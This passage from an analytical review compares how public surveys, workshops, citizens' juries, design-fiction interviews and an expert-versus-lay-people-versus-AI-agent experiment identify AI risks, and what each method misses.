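Mun and colleagues also asked what harm would follow if nobody ever built the AI for this task, or if a government banned it. Risk surveys usually leave this question out. A third of the answers described limits on human potential, such as time wasted on tedious work. About a quarter concerned lost information or help. One participant wrote that immigrants would find it harder to get translations, and another that AI could have saved many lives. About 17 per cent said there would be no harm.

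Participants also answered a question about the benefits of not building the AI. The most common theme, in 43 per cent of the answers, was human growth, meaning that people would depend less on technology, learn more skills and have more contact with one another. One participant thought that doing without AI that helps with grocery shopping would make people go outside.

At the end, 83 per cent of participants said that somebody should develop their chosen use. The researchers converted the earlier ratings to a common scale and tested which best predicted this verdict. Ratings of the harm of not developing the use had the largest effect in favour (a coefficient of 0.27), and ratings of the benefit of not developing it had the largest effect against (−0.20). Ratings of the harms from misuse and from poor performance had smaller effects (−0.08 and −0.12), which were not statistically significant.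 People who expected serious harm from an AI system were therefore not much more likely to reject it.

General attitudes may explain part of this result. Among participants who rejected their chosen use, 55 per cent thought that Tech-X should not exist at all, compared with 14 per cent of the whole sample. People who dislike AI in general will probably also see more advantages in a world without it.

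Concern about missing out also came up in group discussions, although the organisers had not asked about bans. In the workshops that Hohendanner and colleagues held in Nigeria, Japan and Germany, the most widely shared requirement was access to generative AI. Eleven of the 14 groups wanted people to have the skills, equipment or money to use it. These participants mostly assumed that AI would arrive, but feared that some people would be left out. Nigerian groups worried about people without an internet connection, and Japanese groups about children without devices and older people without technical knowledge.

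### What people describe in groups

The workshop discussions began with short summaries of news reports, local where possible, and a "what if" question, such as what would happen if personal AI learning companions became standard in education. Groups traced the consequences up to four steps ahead, voted on which were most worth discussing, and rated how likely and serious each was.

After access, the most common requirement was education and reflective use, which nine of the 14 groups raised. This included keeping people from relying too much on AI and preserving things they value, such as books and the company of others. Six groups asked for accurate, unbiased or otherwise reliable systems, four for privacy protection, and one for energy efficiency. All five Nigerian groups chose education as their subject, so the differences between countries partly reflect different topics.

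The same organisers also used the procedure for systems that analyse faces. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI and FPT*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, reports results from five countries, including the original three. Participants described misuse of data, inaccurate identification, loss of privacy and free expression, changes in people's behaviour, and economic and environmental risks. Free expression does not appear among the requirements for generative AI, where the subjects were schools, public offices and art. The subjects for face recognition included policing and corporate surveillance, which lead more directly to questions about rights.

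In the workshops, each group answered a worksheet question about who would not benefit, or might even suffer, if its aim succeeded. Nigerian participants named booksellers, teachers, and retired people who don't use AI but could still suffer from other people's misunderstandings. Most risk surveys don't include a question about whom a successful system would harm, so this one is useful to copy.

The results of other group exercises are harder to compare with a list of risks. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes British workshops from 2024 and 2025 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Fourteen people, including students, priests and retirees, attended the first two. They completed stories that began with something extraordinary or awful that an AI agent had done, built models of agents from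 Lego and Play-Doh, and explained how their agents might help or harm a community. In a third workshop, 43 officials, AI experts and others assessed whether the inventions were feasible, because the organisers wanted ideas that somebody could build. An expert who dismisses an invention as impractical may also dismiss the unusual harm in its story, which makes this procedure less suited to finding risks.

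A citizens' jury gives a small group of residents more time and a narrower subject. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026), about twenty people in Brussels considered an imaginary AI system that would share out electricity during a shortage. They met for three eight-hour sessions, although some dropped out. The jurors ranked the kinds of households that should receive power first and the values that should guide the system. They also wrote conditions for its use and short utopian or dystopian stories about life with it. The problem the researchers set already included the main danger, that the system would leave the wrong people without power. The jurors decided who those people were and which limits the designers should respect.

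### Do expert lists already include these harms?

Mun and colleagues say the harms in their survey complement those that experts identify. They list distrust in AI, distrust in institutions and stalled progress as harms that are missing from expert accounts or that the public described in more detail. Kieslich and colleagues make a similar claim about the economic pressures and moral dilemmas in the news stories. Whether these harms count as additional depends on which expert list they are compared with. Mun and colleagues used a 2023 framework by Solaiman and colleagues, which already has a heading for trustworthiness and autonomy, according to Kieslich and colleagues.

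The 24-risk taxonomy the Delphi panel used is a harder test because it combines many frameworks. The table below compares it with the harms the researchers call new, and some others from the same studies, on the five levels of difference: category, pathway, victims, ranking and wording. Other readers could reasonably classify some of these harms differently.

| Harm | Raised in | Nearest of the 24 risks | Level of difference |
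|---|---|---|---|
| Medical AI fails and people trust doctors less | Mun and colleagues | Lack of capability or robustness | New pathway |
| AI does research badly and science slows down | Mun and colleagues | Lack of capability or robustness | New pathway, with few steps |
| People lack a service because nobody built it | Mun and colleagues | None | New category |
| Competition leads journalists to publish unchecked AI text | Kieslich and colleagues (news) | False or misleading information | New pathway |
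| Chatbots isolate people and the birth rate falls | Kieslich and colleagues (chatbots) | Overreliance and unsafe use | New pathway |
| Booksellers lose business | Hohendanner and colleagues | Inequality and unemployment | Newly named victims |
| Children without devices fall behind | Hohendanner and colleagues | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Newly named victims |

Distrust in institutions is a new pathway mainly because of its later steps. A hospital can address the cause by making its diagnostic system as accurate as possible, but the system may still make mistakes, and patients who hear about them may avoid doctors as well as the software. Preventing that takes honest explanations and a way to get a second opinion, which readers wouldn't infer from a heading about technical reliability. Distrust in AI itself is harder to classify. One participant wrote that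 "people would lose trust in technology", which could describe a harm or a sensible response to an unreliable product.

The news pathway also calls for different safeguards from those on the expert list. The taxonomy's competitive dynamics heading covers companies racing to release AI systems. In the stories, newsrooms or colleagues compete with each other, and rules about releasing AI models wouldn't stop a tired journalist from skipping a check. An editor could prevent that by giving journalists enough time and requiring a second person to read AI-generated text.

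The taxonomy already includes emotional dependence on AI, the first step toward the falling birth rate. The later steps would fit a category in the other synthesis of expert literature, on systemic risks, which covers lasting changes to social structures and human relationships. The loss of religion might fit there too, but without knowing how chatbots would cause it, we can't tell whether it is a new pathway or just an example of that category.

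The only clear new category is harm from not building a system. The researchers asked about it directly, so participants supplied the examples but not the category. Calling it an "AI risk" also stretches the term, because the harm comes from the absence of AI. A list of dangerous features of AI systems can reasonably leave it out, but a government deciding whether to ban a use of AI needs to consider it, because people could lose a service such as translation.

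The last two rows change who is harmed but little else in the threat model. A bookseller who loses business to AI needs much the same help as other displaced workers. Researchers also already knew about unequal access, since Hohendanner and colleagues cite earlier work on cost and infrastructure problems in Africa. Workshop participants made the problem more concrete by naming the people who would be left out.

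After finishing their stories, writers in the news study considered a European Union proposal to label AI-generated content and said whether it would change the plot. Forty-three thought labels would be highly effective, often because readers would recognise fake news. Twenty-three thought they would have no effect, because readers would ignore them, nobody could enforce the rule, or a malicious character would break it. More studies should test safeguards against imagined harms in this way, because a story in which the villain ignores the label shows how a safeguard could fail, which a heading such as "disinformation" doesn't.

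Experts had raised AI's environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data, but Mun and colleagues found both less common in their participants' answers. Environmental harm appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of answers to either question about developing AI. Environmental costs did not appear in any of the 119 news stories. Kieslich and colleagues attribute this partly to the public being unaware of these costs and partly to instructions that directed attention to the media.

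Public awareness can change quickly. In May 2026 California opened an online consultation on AI to all residents. According to a press release from the governor's office, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), the three themes with the most support were protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, holding AI companies accountable for harm, and setting rules for safe use. One participant asked for more transparency about data centres. The consultation asked about policy priorities and its participants chose to take part, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier surveys. Still, the public's failure to mention a harm in one year is weak evidence that people will keep overlooking it. The experts on the Delphi panel had already listed environmental harm.

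### How often people mention catastrophe

In the *Particip-AI* survey, 5.8 per cent of the answers about misuse (about 17 people) and 2 per cent of those about poor performance (about six people) mentioned human extinction. Distrust in institutions, which the researchers present as one of the survey's distinctive findings, also appeared in 5.8 per cent of the answers about misuse. Because the two concerns were equally common in the answers about misuse, anyone who treats only one of them as an important public concern should explain why.

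Participants could mention extinction, but the researchers didn't ask about it. Tech-X 10 was a powerful system with access to other devices, but the researchers asked how AI would harm individuals by doing one chosen task, such as planning meals or translating a conversation. It is hard to connect tasks like these to human extinction, so the figures are probably lower than the share of participants who would have called extinction possible if asked.

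The other studies gave people less reason to think about catastrophe. The news study asked participants about harm to the news environment. Its closest results to catastrophe were the developers' stories about losing control of AI and some stories in which social division led to real-world conflict. The impacts reported from the chatbot stories include mass unemployment and the falling birth rate, but no sudden catastrophe. Workshop participants were designing a desirable future, and their requirements don't mention catastrophe. The Delphi panel, by contrast, had to give a probability of catastrophic harm for every risk it rated.

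These results therefore can't show that the public worries less about catastrophe than experts do. When researchers at University College London asked AI researchers an open question about their worries, few named an existential threat either.

The studies suggest that specialists described catastrophe in more detail than members of the public did. One survey participant answered "human race eliminated by machines", which gives a result and a culprit but no steps, while the Delphi panel's comment about a laboratory virus at least described how a catastrophe might start. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Delphi researchers printed only selected comments and the survey participants had many other questions to answer. In the news stories, however, lay people and media workers described in detail how harms would happen. People seem to give more steps when they write about a setting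 they know, although the story format also required them.

### How much the organisers decide

Critics object that participants can only work with what the organisers give them. The organisers choose the technology and the question, decide what to explain beforehand, and turn the results into a list. If a briefing covers bias and participants then mention bias, they may just be repeating the briefing.

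Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from people who run these exercises. The Brussels jury used an approach called guidance ethics, in which participants discuss how to introduce a technology into society responsibly. Pop Stefanija and Heyman point out that this approach leaves no room to ask whether anyone should use the technology at all. Jurors could write a dystopian story about AI that distributes electricity, but their official task was to set conditions for its use. A juror who thought a computer should never make such decisions would have struggled to get that view into the final list.

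None of the 14 groups in the workshops in Nigeria, Japan and Germany rejected generative AI, although they were allowed to. That may be what the participants wanted, or the way the workshops were run may have influenced them. They had volunteered for a discussion about AI, and before considering its consequences they had used it to make a greeting card for people in other countries. They had also received reading material and heard short talks about its risks and benefits. When their ideas ran low, the facilitators handed out cards with four kinds of risk from the academic literature, with real examples. Schneiders and colleagues, who began their British workshops with examples of good and bad AI, answer "No. Of course not" when they ask themselves whether they are really objective.

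Defenders of these methods reply that people can't discuss a technology they don't understand. In the British workshops, participants needed a shared idea of what an AI agent was before they could invent one. The Brussels jury spent a third of its time on learning, with expert witnesses who covered both benefits and risks. Pop Stefanija and Heyman argue that this lets people without technical training interpret their own experience and take part as equals. Hohendanner and colleagues defend their risk cards as a way to balance overly optimistic accounts of AI that participants may have heard elsewhere.

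Another reply is that experts have a point of view too. Pop Stefanija and Heyman argue that expert-led ethics often presents the judgments of a few developers and consultants as neutral and valid for everyone, while a jury openly relies on people with different circumstances. Kieslich and colleagues, more modestly, accept that the wording of the task affects the results and present scenario writing as an addition to expert methods.

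Some proposals would change who the organisers are. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of national governments and the companies building the most advanced AI. Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. Independence would make it harder for a company or government to keep an awkward question off the agenda, but the new organisers would still have to choose the question and the briefing.

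These replies are good reasons to consult the public and to brief people properly. They don't show which risks the participants added, because that depends on what people would have said without the briefing. The workshops in Nigeria, Japan and Germany came close to showing this. Facilitators held back the risk cards until the groups were running out of ideas, so someone could compare the sticky notes written before and after the cards were introduced, but the published requirements combine the two. A citizens' assembly could easily collect the same evidence by asking its members to write down their worries before the first expert speaks.

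## What does design fiction bring out that a direct question does not?

A direct question such as "What could go wrong with tracking people at work?" leaves people to think of their own example. Design fiction gives them an invented product, often with a name, a price and a sales pitch. Its supporters argue that people notice more when they react to something that specific. The idea is plausible, and a 2017 study shows in detail how it might work, but the study had no comparison group that answered a direct question instead.

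### Why invent a product?

Julian Bleecker described design fiction as "making things that tell stories" in the Near Future Laboratory's *Design Fiction* (2009). Science fiction gets people talking about how they live and what technology does to them, and Bleecker wanted designers to use objects to start the same conversations. He wanted to challenge the future that engineers and accountants tend to assume, in which everything becomes faster, smaller and cheaper and gains more features.

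The Near Future Laboratory's *The Critical Function of Design Fiction* (2024) applies the idea to AI and suggests making the quick start guide for an AI toaster oven. Anyone who writes that guide has to decide whether the oven needs an account and whose, whether a guest can use it, and what the owner should do if it mistakes a plastic tray for food. People can answer a question about "AI in the home" without considering these details, which they often disagree about more than the general idea.

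In *Speculative Everything*, the designers Dunne and Raby (2013) observe that people debate biotechnology as citizens, in general terms of right and wrong, but often set those principles aside when they buy something. This matters because new technologies enter everyday life through what people buy. A fictional product makes viewers respond as citizens and consumers at once, and the two responses may conflict.

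One of their examples is *Belief Systems*, a 2009 project by Bernd Hopfengaertner. A woman pays a machine for a teapot. Hundreds of teapots flash past on a screen, and the machine stops at the one it infers she wants from tiny movements in her face. In another scene, a person studies her own facial muscles so that she can stop them from revealing her feelings. A complaint about inaccurate emotion recognition would miss the problem in the second scene, which is that people would have to guard their faces even if the machine never made a mistake.

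Dunne and Raby also say that the technology should be scientifically possible, and that a believable series of events, even an invented one, should lead from the present to the scenario. The object should look as if it belongs in daily life. People dismiss it as art if it is too strange and accept it without questioning it if it is too normal.

Dunne and Raby judge a design's success mainly by whether it gets people thinking and arguing. James Auger and Jimmy Loizeau designed a clock that catches flies and digests them for power, and Dunne and Raby call the series it belongs to extremely successful because it generated debate online, in the press and on television. That standard is reasonable for work meant to provoke, but to identify risks we would also need to know which harms people raised and whether anyone had thought of them before.

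### From an implanted chip to an argument about sick leave

In *Eliciting Values Reflections by Engaging Privacy Futures Using Design Workbooks*, Wong, Mulligan and colleagues (2017) interviewed ten graduate students in the San Francisco Bay Area, nine of them from a programme that trains people for technology jobs. They used a design workbook, which is a collection of proposals for products that nobody intends to build.

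The workbook began with four technologies. Three came from *The Circle*, a 2013 novel by Dave Eggers: a camera the size of a lollipop, a tracking chip for children, and a neighbourhood watch system that flags strangers. The fourth, a sensor that detects breathing and heartbeat through walls, already existed as a prototype. The designers then imagined each technology with new users in new settings. The child's chip, for example, became products for employers, couples and advertisers. They made 15 designs, which looked like Amazon pages, company websites, advertisements and app screens.

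Each participant spent about an hour looking through all the designs and thinking aloud. The researchers explained that the products were conceptual but did not mention that the subject was privacy. They occasionally asked how comfortable participants felt with a design and what technical, legal or social changes they would make.

Many of the concerns started from a small detail:

| Fictional product | Detail | Concern a participant raised |
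|---|---|---|
| TruWork, a chip implanted in employees | The slogan "Is John really sick today?" | People have many reasons for not telling an employer why they are at home, and checking up on them is unfair |
| NeighborWatch Pro, which flags "suspicious" people | A testimonial from "William", who calls it fair and unbiased | The teenagers it drives out may not find it fair |
| CoupleTrack, a chip for people in a relationship | The chip sits under the skin | Wearers forget about it, so they stop choosing to share |
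| A hidden camera that streams live video | A price of about $59 | Everyone uses it for everything, and people's idea of wrongdoing expands |
| A sensor that monitors a grandmother | It reports her mood as well as her pulse | Whether she is happy is hers to tell |

Privacy was already a familiar category, so none of these concerns opens a new one, but some add a pathway. Obtaining a couple's consent before implanting the chip would not address the problem of forgetting. The participant who raised this problem was working on a similar device, a charm that couples carry, and thought the crucial difference was that they could put it down. The remedy is therefore a removable device. The concern about cheap cameras also goes beyond the usual complaint about being filmed. Once parents can easily check whether a nanny collects the children on time, small lapses start to count as offences.

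These results fit the theory that details expose conflicts, but leaving out some details may have helped too. The researchers specified the social details, such as who buys the product and what the advertisement promises, but deliberately left out how the technology works. When participants asked how it worked, the interviewers invited them to suggest several possibilities. One participant, a data scientist, realised that an airport system could flag people because of their criminal records or because it predicted that they would commit a crime. He could accept the first but not the second. If the workbook had specified one version, he might never have compared them.

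Some participants didn't want to improve the products. They felt torn when asked what they would change, because suggesting a change would mean accepting that the product could exist. One proposed strict rules for hidden cameras, including a petition to the government, but then said that even with those rules, no good would come of the cameras. A questionnaire that asked only for safeguards would have missed that objection.

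### What the workbook study cannot tell us

All ten participants saw the workbook, so the study has no comparison group. The researchers did make three versions of it (a hardcover book, sketches and cards), and participants reacted differently to one design depending on the version. That design, SeeChange Angles, showed hidden cameras watching a conference room from nine angles. In the book and the cards, the photographs showed the room where the interview was taking place, and several participants looked around for the cameras. Participants who saw the sketches assumed the room was a generic one. But the researchers weren't trying to measure this difference. They switched formats as they learned which worked best, and only one person saw the book and three saw the cards.

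The concerns may also have come from sources other than the fictional products. The students had taken courses on the social side of technology. The designers had used a framework for analysing privacy to make the workbook, and had written slogans meant to make people more aware of privacy. It is therefore unsurprising that participants talked about privacy without being told to. They also compared the designs with *1984*, *Black Mirror* and *Minority Report*. The data scientist cited *Minority Report* when he objected to predicting crime, so he may already have had that worry.

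A fair test would need at least three groups. One would see the TruWork website. A second would read a plain description of the same chip, including that employers could use it to check whether someone was ill. A third would answer a question about the risks of tracking employees. Researchers who did not know which group an answer came from would then count the distinct pathways. If the first two groups identified equally many, and both identified more than the third, the detail would explain the difference and a plain description would be enough. If the website group identified more than the description group, the fiction itself would be helping.

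The test would also need participants from outside technology courses. A later workbook study, *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024), used the method with users and other stakeholders of smart home cameras. Its designs initially explored privacy between "primary" and "non-primary" users, a distinction that matters in any home where one person controls a camera and others in the household are recorded by it.

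### Fiction and role-play about AI

Barnett and colleagues describe several projects that apply similar methods to AI or to software in general. In one, by Ehsan and colleagues, scenarios helped people foresee harms from AI systems. A participant with experience of many AI ethics tools said that clients hated how abstract those tools were and would love this one because it was specific. This comparison is about what clients like, and they could prefer a specific tool even if it revealed the same harms as an abstract one.

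Merrill built scenarios into a role-playing game in which software developers look for security threats, reasoning that the threats a team recognises depend partly on who is involved and what the business wants. If so, a game could help by giving a developer who plays an attacker permission to describe a weakness that might be awkward to bring up in an ordinary meeting. This benefit would have little to do with vivid detail. A private, anonymous question might achieve the same thing, so it would make a useful comparison.

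Klassen and Fiesler used *Black Mirror*, a television series about the dark side of technology, to encourage ethical reflection in computing education. In their review, Barnett and colleagues classify the people who created the scenarios as non-experts and rate them as having full control of the process, the highest level of participation. But the exercise was meant for teaching, so it could succeed by getting students to learn to look for harms, even if every harm they imagined was already in a textbook.

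In a study by Nunes and colleagues, participants worked with model cards, which are standard documents describing a machine-learning model. The cards prompted participants to discuss the ethics of their development decisions, but participants recorded only the decisions they considered ethical, so the finished cards left out the doubtful ones they had discussed. This suggests that some of the advantage of workshops and interviews over written questions may come from listening to the discussion, with or without a fictional product.

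Barnett and colleagues coded features such as who created and evaluated the scenarios in each paper, but not whether the study had a comparison group. So their review can't show how often researchers have tested fiction against a direct question.

*Negotiating AI Boundaries Through Participatory Futuring* (Thys, Gutierrez Lopez et al., 2026) proposes using fictional futures to bring out disagreements about what AI should be allowed to do, but has no results yet. Participants would first map current practices and who has authority over them, then encounter four futures through design fiction, role-play or prototypes: few limits on AI, a complete ban after an incident, regulation from above, and rules that vary with the context. Facilitators would work out whether each conflict came from different priorities, incompatible worldviews or a dispute over who should decide. Finally, mixed groups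 would sort uses of AI into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and write down any remaining disagreement.

The example is a hypothetical case in which AI grades university work. Lecturers fear losing their skills, students worry about fairness, and administrators want a system that can handle large numbers. Thys and colleagues supplied these reactions themselves, and most people would guess the same ones, so the example gives no reason to think the four futures would reveal more than a survey of staff and students.

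Their argument for letting people reject AI is better supported. They cite a survey of 80 participatory AI projects in which 85 per cent of the participation came after the project team had set the system's scope, and only 5 per cent allowed participants to rule out AI as a solution. In most of these projects, the people who didn't want to improve the hidden camera would have had no way to express that view. The Brussels jury on electricity faced the same restriction. Design fiction doesn't necessarily remove this restriction, because an organiser can still ask only how to improve the fictional product.

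### Who writes the scenarios

Only ten of the papers that Barnett and colleagues reviewed aimed mainly to anticipate threats. Their appendix also records who created each paper's scenarios. Experts here are people with a professional background in the technology or the field where it is used.

| Main aim | Papers | Experts | Experts and non-experts | Non-experts | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
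| Learn what stakeholders need and value | 22 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Help marginalised groups imagine their own futures | 12 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Explore reactions to new technologies | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only one of the ten papers on threats relied on scenarios created by non-experts alone, and it dealt with virtual reality. Experts created the scenarios in two of the four papers on AI, and mixed groups created them in the other two. Non-experts had the largest role in the projects for marginalised groups, so in this literature too, who takes part and what they are asked to do often change together.

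The table classifies each paper by one main aim, so the categories are less strict than they appear. The study of American chatbot stories, for example, is listed under needs and values, although many of the stories described harms. The 49 papers not listed under threat models are therefore also worth reading for them.

How far ahead these methods typically look also matters. In *Let's Talk Futures*, Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on human-computer interaction, the field that produces much of the academic work on design fiction. They found that 205 of 2,621 highly cited papers from 2008 to 2023 that contained words about the future, or about 8 per cent, discussed the future in any depth. They argue that the field's usual methods focus on immediate events and concrete uses of technology, at the expense of distant futures and the routes to them. Other researchers in the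 field have called for work on consequences 5 to 20 years ahead.

Fictional products may have a similar bias towards certain kinds of harm. A product page needs a customer, and the workbook's designs all had a recognisable user, such as a parent, an employer or a police officer. It is harder to advertise a race between AI companies or a system that has escaped human control, although a designer could cover either in a fictional newspaper or accident report. Someone who studied only fictional products would probably hear a lot about unfair employers and little about catastrophe, whatever the participants believed.

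### Whose future is it, and can it be wrong?

Critics object that a design fiction reflects the outlook of whoever made it. Wong and Nguyen (2021) report complaints that these projects appear in exhibitions and the media, far from everyday practice, and that some techniques limit who gets to imagine the future. Harrington and Dillahunt, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, observe that popular design fictions rarely represent marginalised people and centre on the needs of affluent white citizens in rich countries. Sanchez and colleagues similarly argue that an influential vision of twenty-first-century computing mostly reproduced the ideals of the American middle class.

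The objection is fair, and it affects which risks people find. If a designer never imagines a tenant whose landlord installs the camera, participants may not either. Dunne and Raby accept part of it. They ask who decides which future is preferable, and say that designers should not define futures for everyone else. They propose that designers work with experts such as ethicists and economists and then invite public debate, but professionals still make the first version. The projects in which non-experts create the scenarios go further in addressing the objection.

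Another criticism is that nobody can show a design fiction to be wrong. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance has to explain why if it doesn't happen, while the inventor of TruWork can always say that the chip was only a provocation. Dunne and Raby would agree but see no problem, because they use possible futures to discuss what people want and don't want, and call predicting the future of technology "a pointless activity". They also question whether anyone should measure the success of critical design, since "it's not a science after all".

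Blythe and Encinas (2018) offer a stronger defence in *Research Fiction and Thought Experiments in Design*. Physicists and philosophers also use fiction in their thought experiments, and nobody rejects these just because the events never happened. Blythe and Encinas argue that design fiction can work the same way, by creating ambiguous objects that help people think carefully about a technology's possible effects.

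This defence works for a project that only raises questions. But critics can fault a thought experiment if its conclusion doesn't follow, and they can examine a design fiction in the same way if it claims to identify a threat. They can ask whether the employer would have access to the data and whether the employee could refuse. Dunne and Raby demand a believable route from the present, which gives critics something to check. Sanchez and colleagues found that researchers seldom check it, and that work on the far future often skips the intermediate steps. Without those steps, a scenario describes an outcome but not how it would come about, which makes it hard to choose a safeguard. A vivid scenario may also seem more probable than it is, though this is a bigger problem when people rate risks than when they list them.

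Dunne and Raby warn that a project might give people a harmful idea, or make them more accepting of a technology by getting them used to it. They think the benefits far outweigh both dangers. That may be true of a clock that eats flies, but a detailed fiction about misusing AI to make a weapon would need more caution.

Participants sometimes check a scenario's plausibility themselves. In the workbook study, several saw no scientific basis for a dating service that matched people by heartbeat. Another said the version of the children's chip for advertisers would "never happen" because of privacy laws and public attitudes to implants. The objection to the dating service is about the technology and may be decisive, but the objection to the chip depends on laws and attitudes that can change. An interviewer could ask what would have to happen before a company could sell the chip, and the answer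 would supply the missing steps of the threat model.

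## What happens when experts and lay people do the same exercise?

Fröhling and colleagues had 42 experts and 42 lay people in the United States each do the same task, a Futures Wheel on one of four AI products. AI agents did the task too. Without AI help, the experts and lay people listed about the same number of risks overall. Their lists for the product examined most closely below had little in common, but the difference may be partly due to chance, because each list came from only six people.

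### How the experiment worked

The products ranged from one already in wide use to one that exists only as an idea. A chatbot companion talks to lonely people at any hour. The AI soft toy answers children's questions about science. A griefbot imitates a dead relative from old messages and other records. The "Death App" would match people considering assisted dying with providers. The researchers chose such an early idea on purpose, because supporters of "Science Fiction Science", which studies how people behave in simulated futures, advise against using the method on technology so far from being built.

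Each expert considered a product related to their job. Software engineers, product developers and interface designers considered the chatbot, school staff the toy, psychologists the griefbot, and doctors and nurses the Death App. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Working alone, each person read a description of the product and its known limitations, then wrote down consequences in three rounds.

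Twenty-four experts and 24 lay people worked without AI, with six experts and six lay people per product. Another 18 experts and 18 lay people considered the toy, the griefbot or the Death App with optional help from an AI system. They could use a chat window to explore what they might have missed and a button to generate consequences.

The AI agents were six instances of GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model. The researchers gave each one a different attitude to AI: alarmed, skeptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a trial without these attitudes, more than 90 per cent of the third-round consequences were risks rather than benefits. The agents went through the same three rounds without seeing one another's answers, and the researchers repeated the exercise 30 times for each product. Language models then separated risks from benefits and removed duplicates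 in both the agents' and the people's answers.

A panel of 170 professionals rated the risks written by AI agents, and a separate panel of 120 rated those written by people. Both panels included managers, designers, developers, lawyers and healthcare workers. They judged each risk's likelihood and severity, decided whether it was systemic, and scored ten statements, such as one about never having heard of the risk. They did not know whether a person or an AI system had written it, so prejudice against machine-written text could not affect the scores. But each panel saw risks from only one source, so differences between the panels could explain some of the results. Having one panel rate both sets would have avoided this problem.

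### What each group listed

The main text of the paper and its appendix disagree on several results. The appendix has the more detailed figures, including these counts of distinct risks:

| | Chatbot | Toy | Griefbot | Death App |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts without AI | 30 | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Lay people without AI | 14 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| Experts with AI help | Not tested | 23 | 33 | 32 |
| Lay people with AI help | Not tested | 13 | 33 | 23 |
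| AI agents | 25 | 27 | 32 | 26 |

Without AI, the experts listed 64 risks in total and the lay people 66. The experts listed many more risks than the lay people for the chatbot and far fewer for the Death App. With six people in a group, one energetic participant could produce a gap that large.

AI help made more difference to the experts. On the three products tested with and without it, their total rose from 34 to 88, while the lay people's rose from 52 to 69. Different people took part in the two conditions, so some of the increase may be due to chance. The help also seems to have changed what people wrote. Without it, one lay participant wrote about the griefbot, "There's so much that I would never know about them". With it, lay participants listed declines in traditional mourning rituals and grief support, both similar to risks on the agents' list.

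The raters judged 93 per cent of the agents' risks to be systemic. For people working without AI, the share was 12 to 43 per cent for most groups and products. Neither experts nor lay people consistently had the higher share. Only 12 per cent of the experts' griefbot risks counted as systemic, compared with 43 per cent of the lay people's, but all seven of the experts' Death App risks did. The gap between agents and people is smaller in the appendix, which averages the individual ratings. There, 78 to 86 per cent of the ratings of agents' risks were "systemic", compared with 52 to 68 per cent for people's.

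The agents scored high partly because of their instructions. In the third round, the researchers told them to list systemic consequences and gave them a definition that mentioned international markets, public health and society as a whole. The score is also a poor measure of a threat model's quality. "Global AI technology adoption is severely hindered" is systemic, but a griefbot company could do little with it. Specialists who reviewed the agents' lists rejected some entries for similar reasons. One said data breaches could happen with any AI product, and another doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion.

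People's risks score low on novelty in the main text, between 1 and 2.3 out of 5 for most products. But in the appendix, their average scores range from 2.75 to 3.11 and the agents' from 2.88 to 2.95, so there was hardly any difference. The agents scored higher for originality on the griefbot, 3.26 to 2.71. These tables combine experts and lay people, so they can't be used to tell which group had more novel ideas. A risk may also seem new to a rater only because they haven't read a list that already includes it.

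The raters found people's risks easier to use than the agents'. They thought they would need to learn much less before engaging with risks that people had identified without AI. They rated the agents' griefbot risks as more useful for policymaking than the people's (4.03 against 3.16 for people working without AI), but saw little difference for the toy.

The appendix doesn't support the main text's further claim that political and economic concerns were entirely absent from people's answers. Fröhling and colleagues suggest, to explain the reported absence, that people notice policy-level threats only when they feel personally vulnerable. But of the 130 risks that people listed without AI, 15 (12 per cent) were political or economic, compared with 14 of the agents' 110 (13 per cent). People listed falling sales, lost jobs and corporate monopolies on assisted suicide, among other risks. The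 agents named more political risks, seven against two, but five of the seven concerned the Death App. None of these lists contained an environmental risk.

The researchers also argue that lay people turn systemic risks into personal threats. One of their examples is that somebody could use the Death App against unwilling people, but the appendix attributes this risk to an expert. When considering the griefbot, lay people also wrote that society could collapse and many people could die. Those harms are as large as any on the agents' lists, although the printed entries don't explain how they would happen.

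### The toy, item by item

For the toy, the appendix lists seven risks from lay people and seven from school staff, all written without AI. Matching them takes some judgment, because most are only a few words long. The last column uses the same levels of difference as before, except ranking, because the lists are unranked.

| Lay people | School staff | Level of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Children "will remain stupid" | Over-reliance on technology | Wording |
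| Sales fall | Parents lose trust in the toy and turn against similar products | Wording, though only the staff give a cause |
| Children blame other people for wrong things they learned from AI | Misinformation or misinterpretation | Pathway |
| None | Children pass wrong information on to others | Pathway |
| None | Parents depend on AI | Victims |
| Social difficulties | None | Category |
| Trouble adjusting, or mistrust of animals and toys | None | Category |
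| Friends leave a child who prefers the toy | None | Category |
| Children get ahead of their class and become bored or frustrated | None | Category |
| None | Privacy and data concerns | Category |
| None | Identity theft | Category |

Lay people and school staff named two of the same risks, on a fairly generous reading, and a third pair of risks matches only in category. Lay people added children's relationships and boredom at school, while school staff added the misuse of data. A manufacturer that consulted only the staff could protect children's data and correct the toy's mistakes but still sell a toy that caused a child to lose her friends.

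This difference was probably due to chance and doesn't show that lay people overlook privacy. The lay people who considered the chatbot listed the misuse of personal data by third parties. And when six other school staff considered the toy with AI help, none of their eight printed risks concerned privacy.

The difference over relationships is a little more robust, because lay people who had AI help also wrote about stunted relationships, and the second group of school staff, like the first, did not list children's friendships. But experts who considered the chatbot listed loneliness, withdrawal and family problems, so experts do know about isolation. School staff may have been thinking mainly about learning when they considered an educational toy.

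The most surprising risk is that the toy teaches a child so well that the child gets bored in class. None of the 12 school staff listed it, although it concerns the classroom. It also needs a different safeguard from the others. Making the toy's answers more accurate wouldn't help, but a teacher could give the child harder work.

### What the domain leaders added

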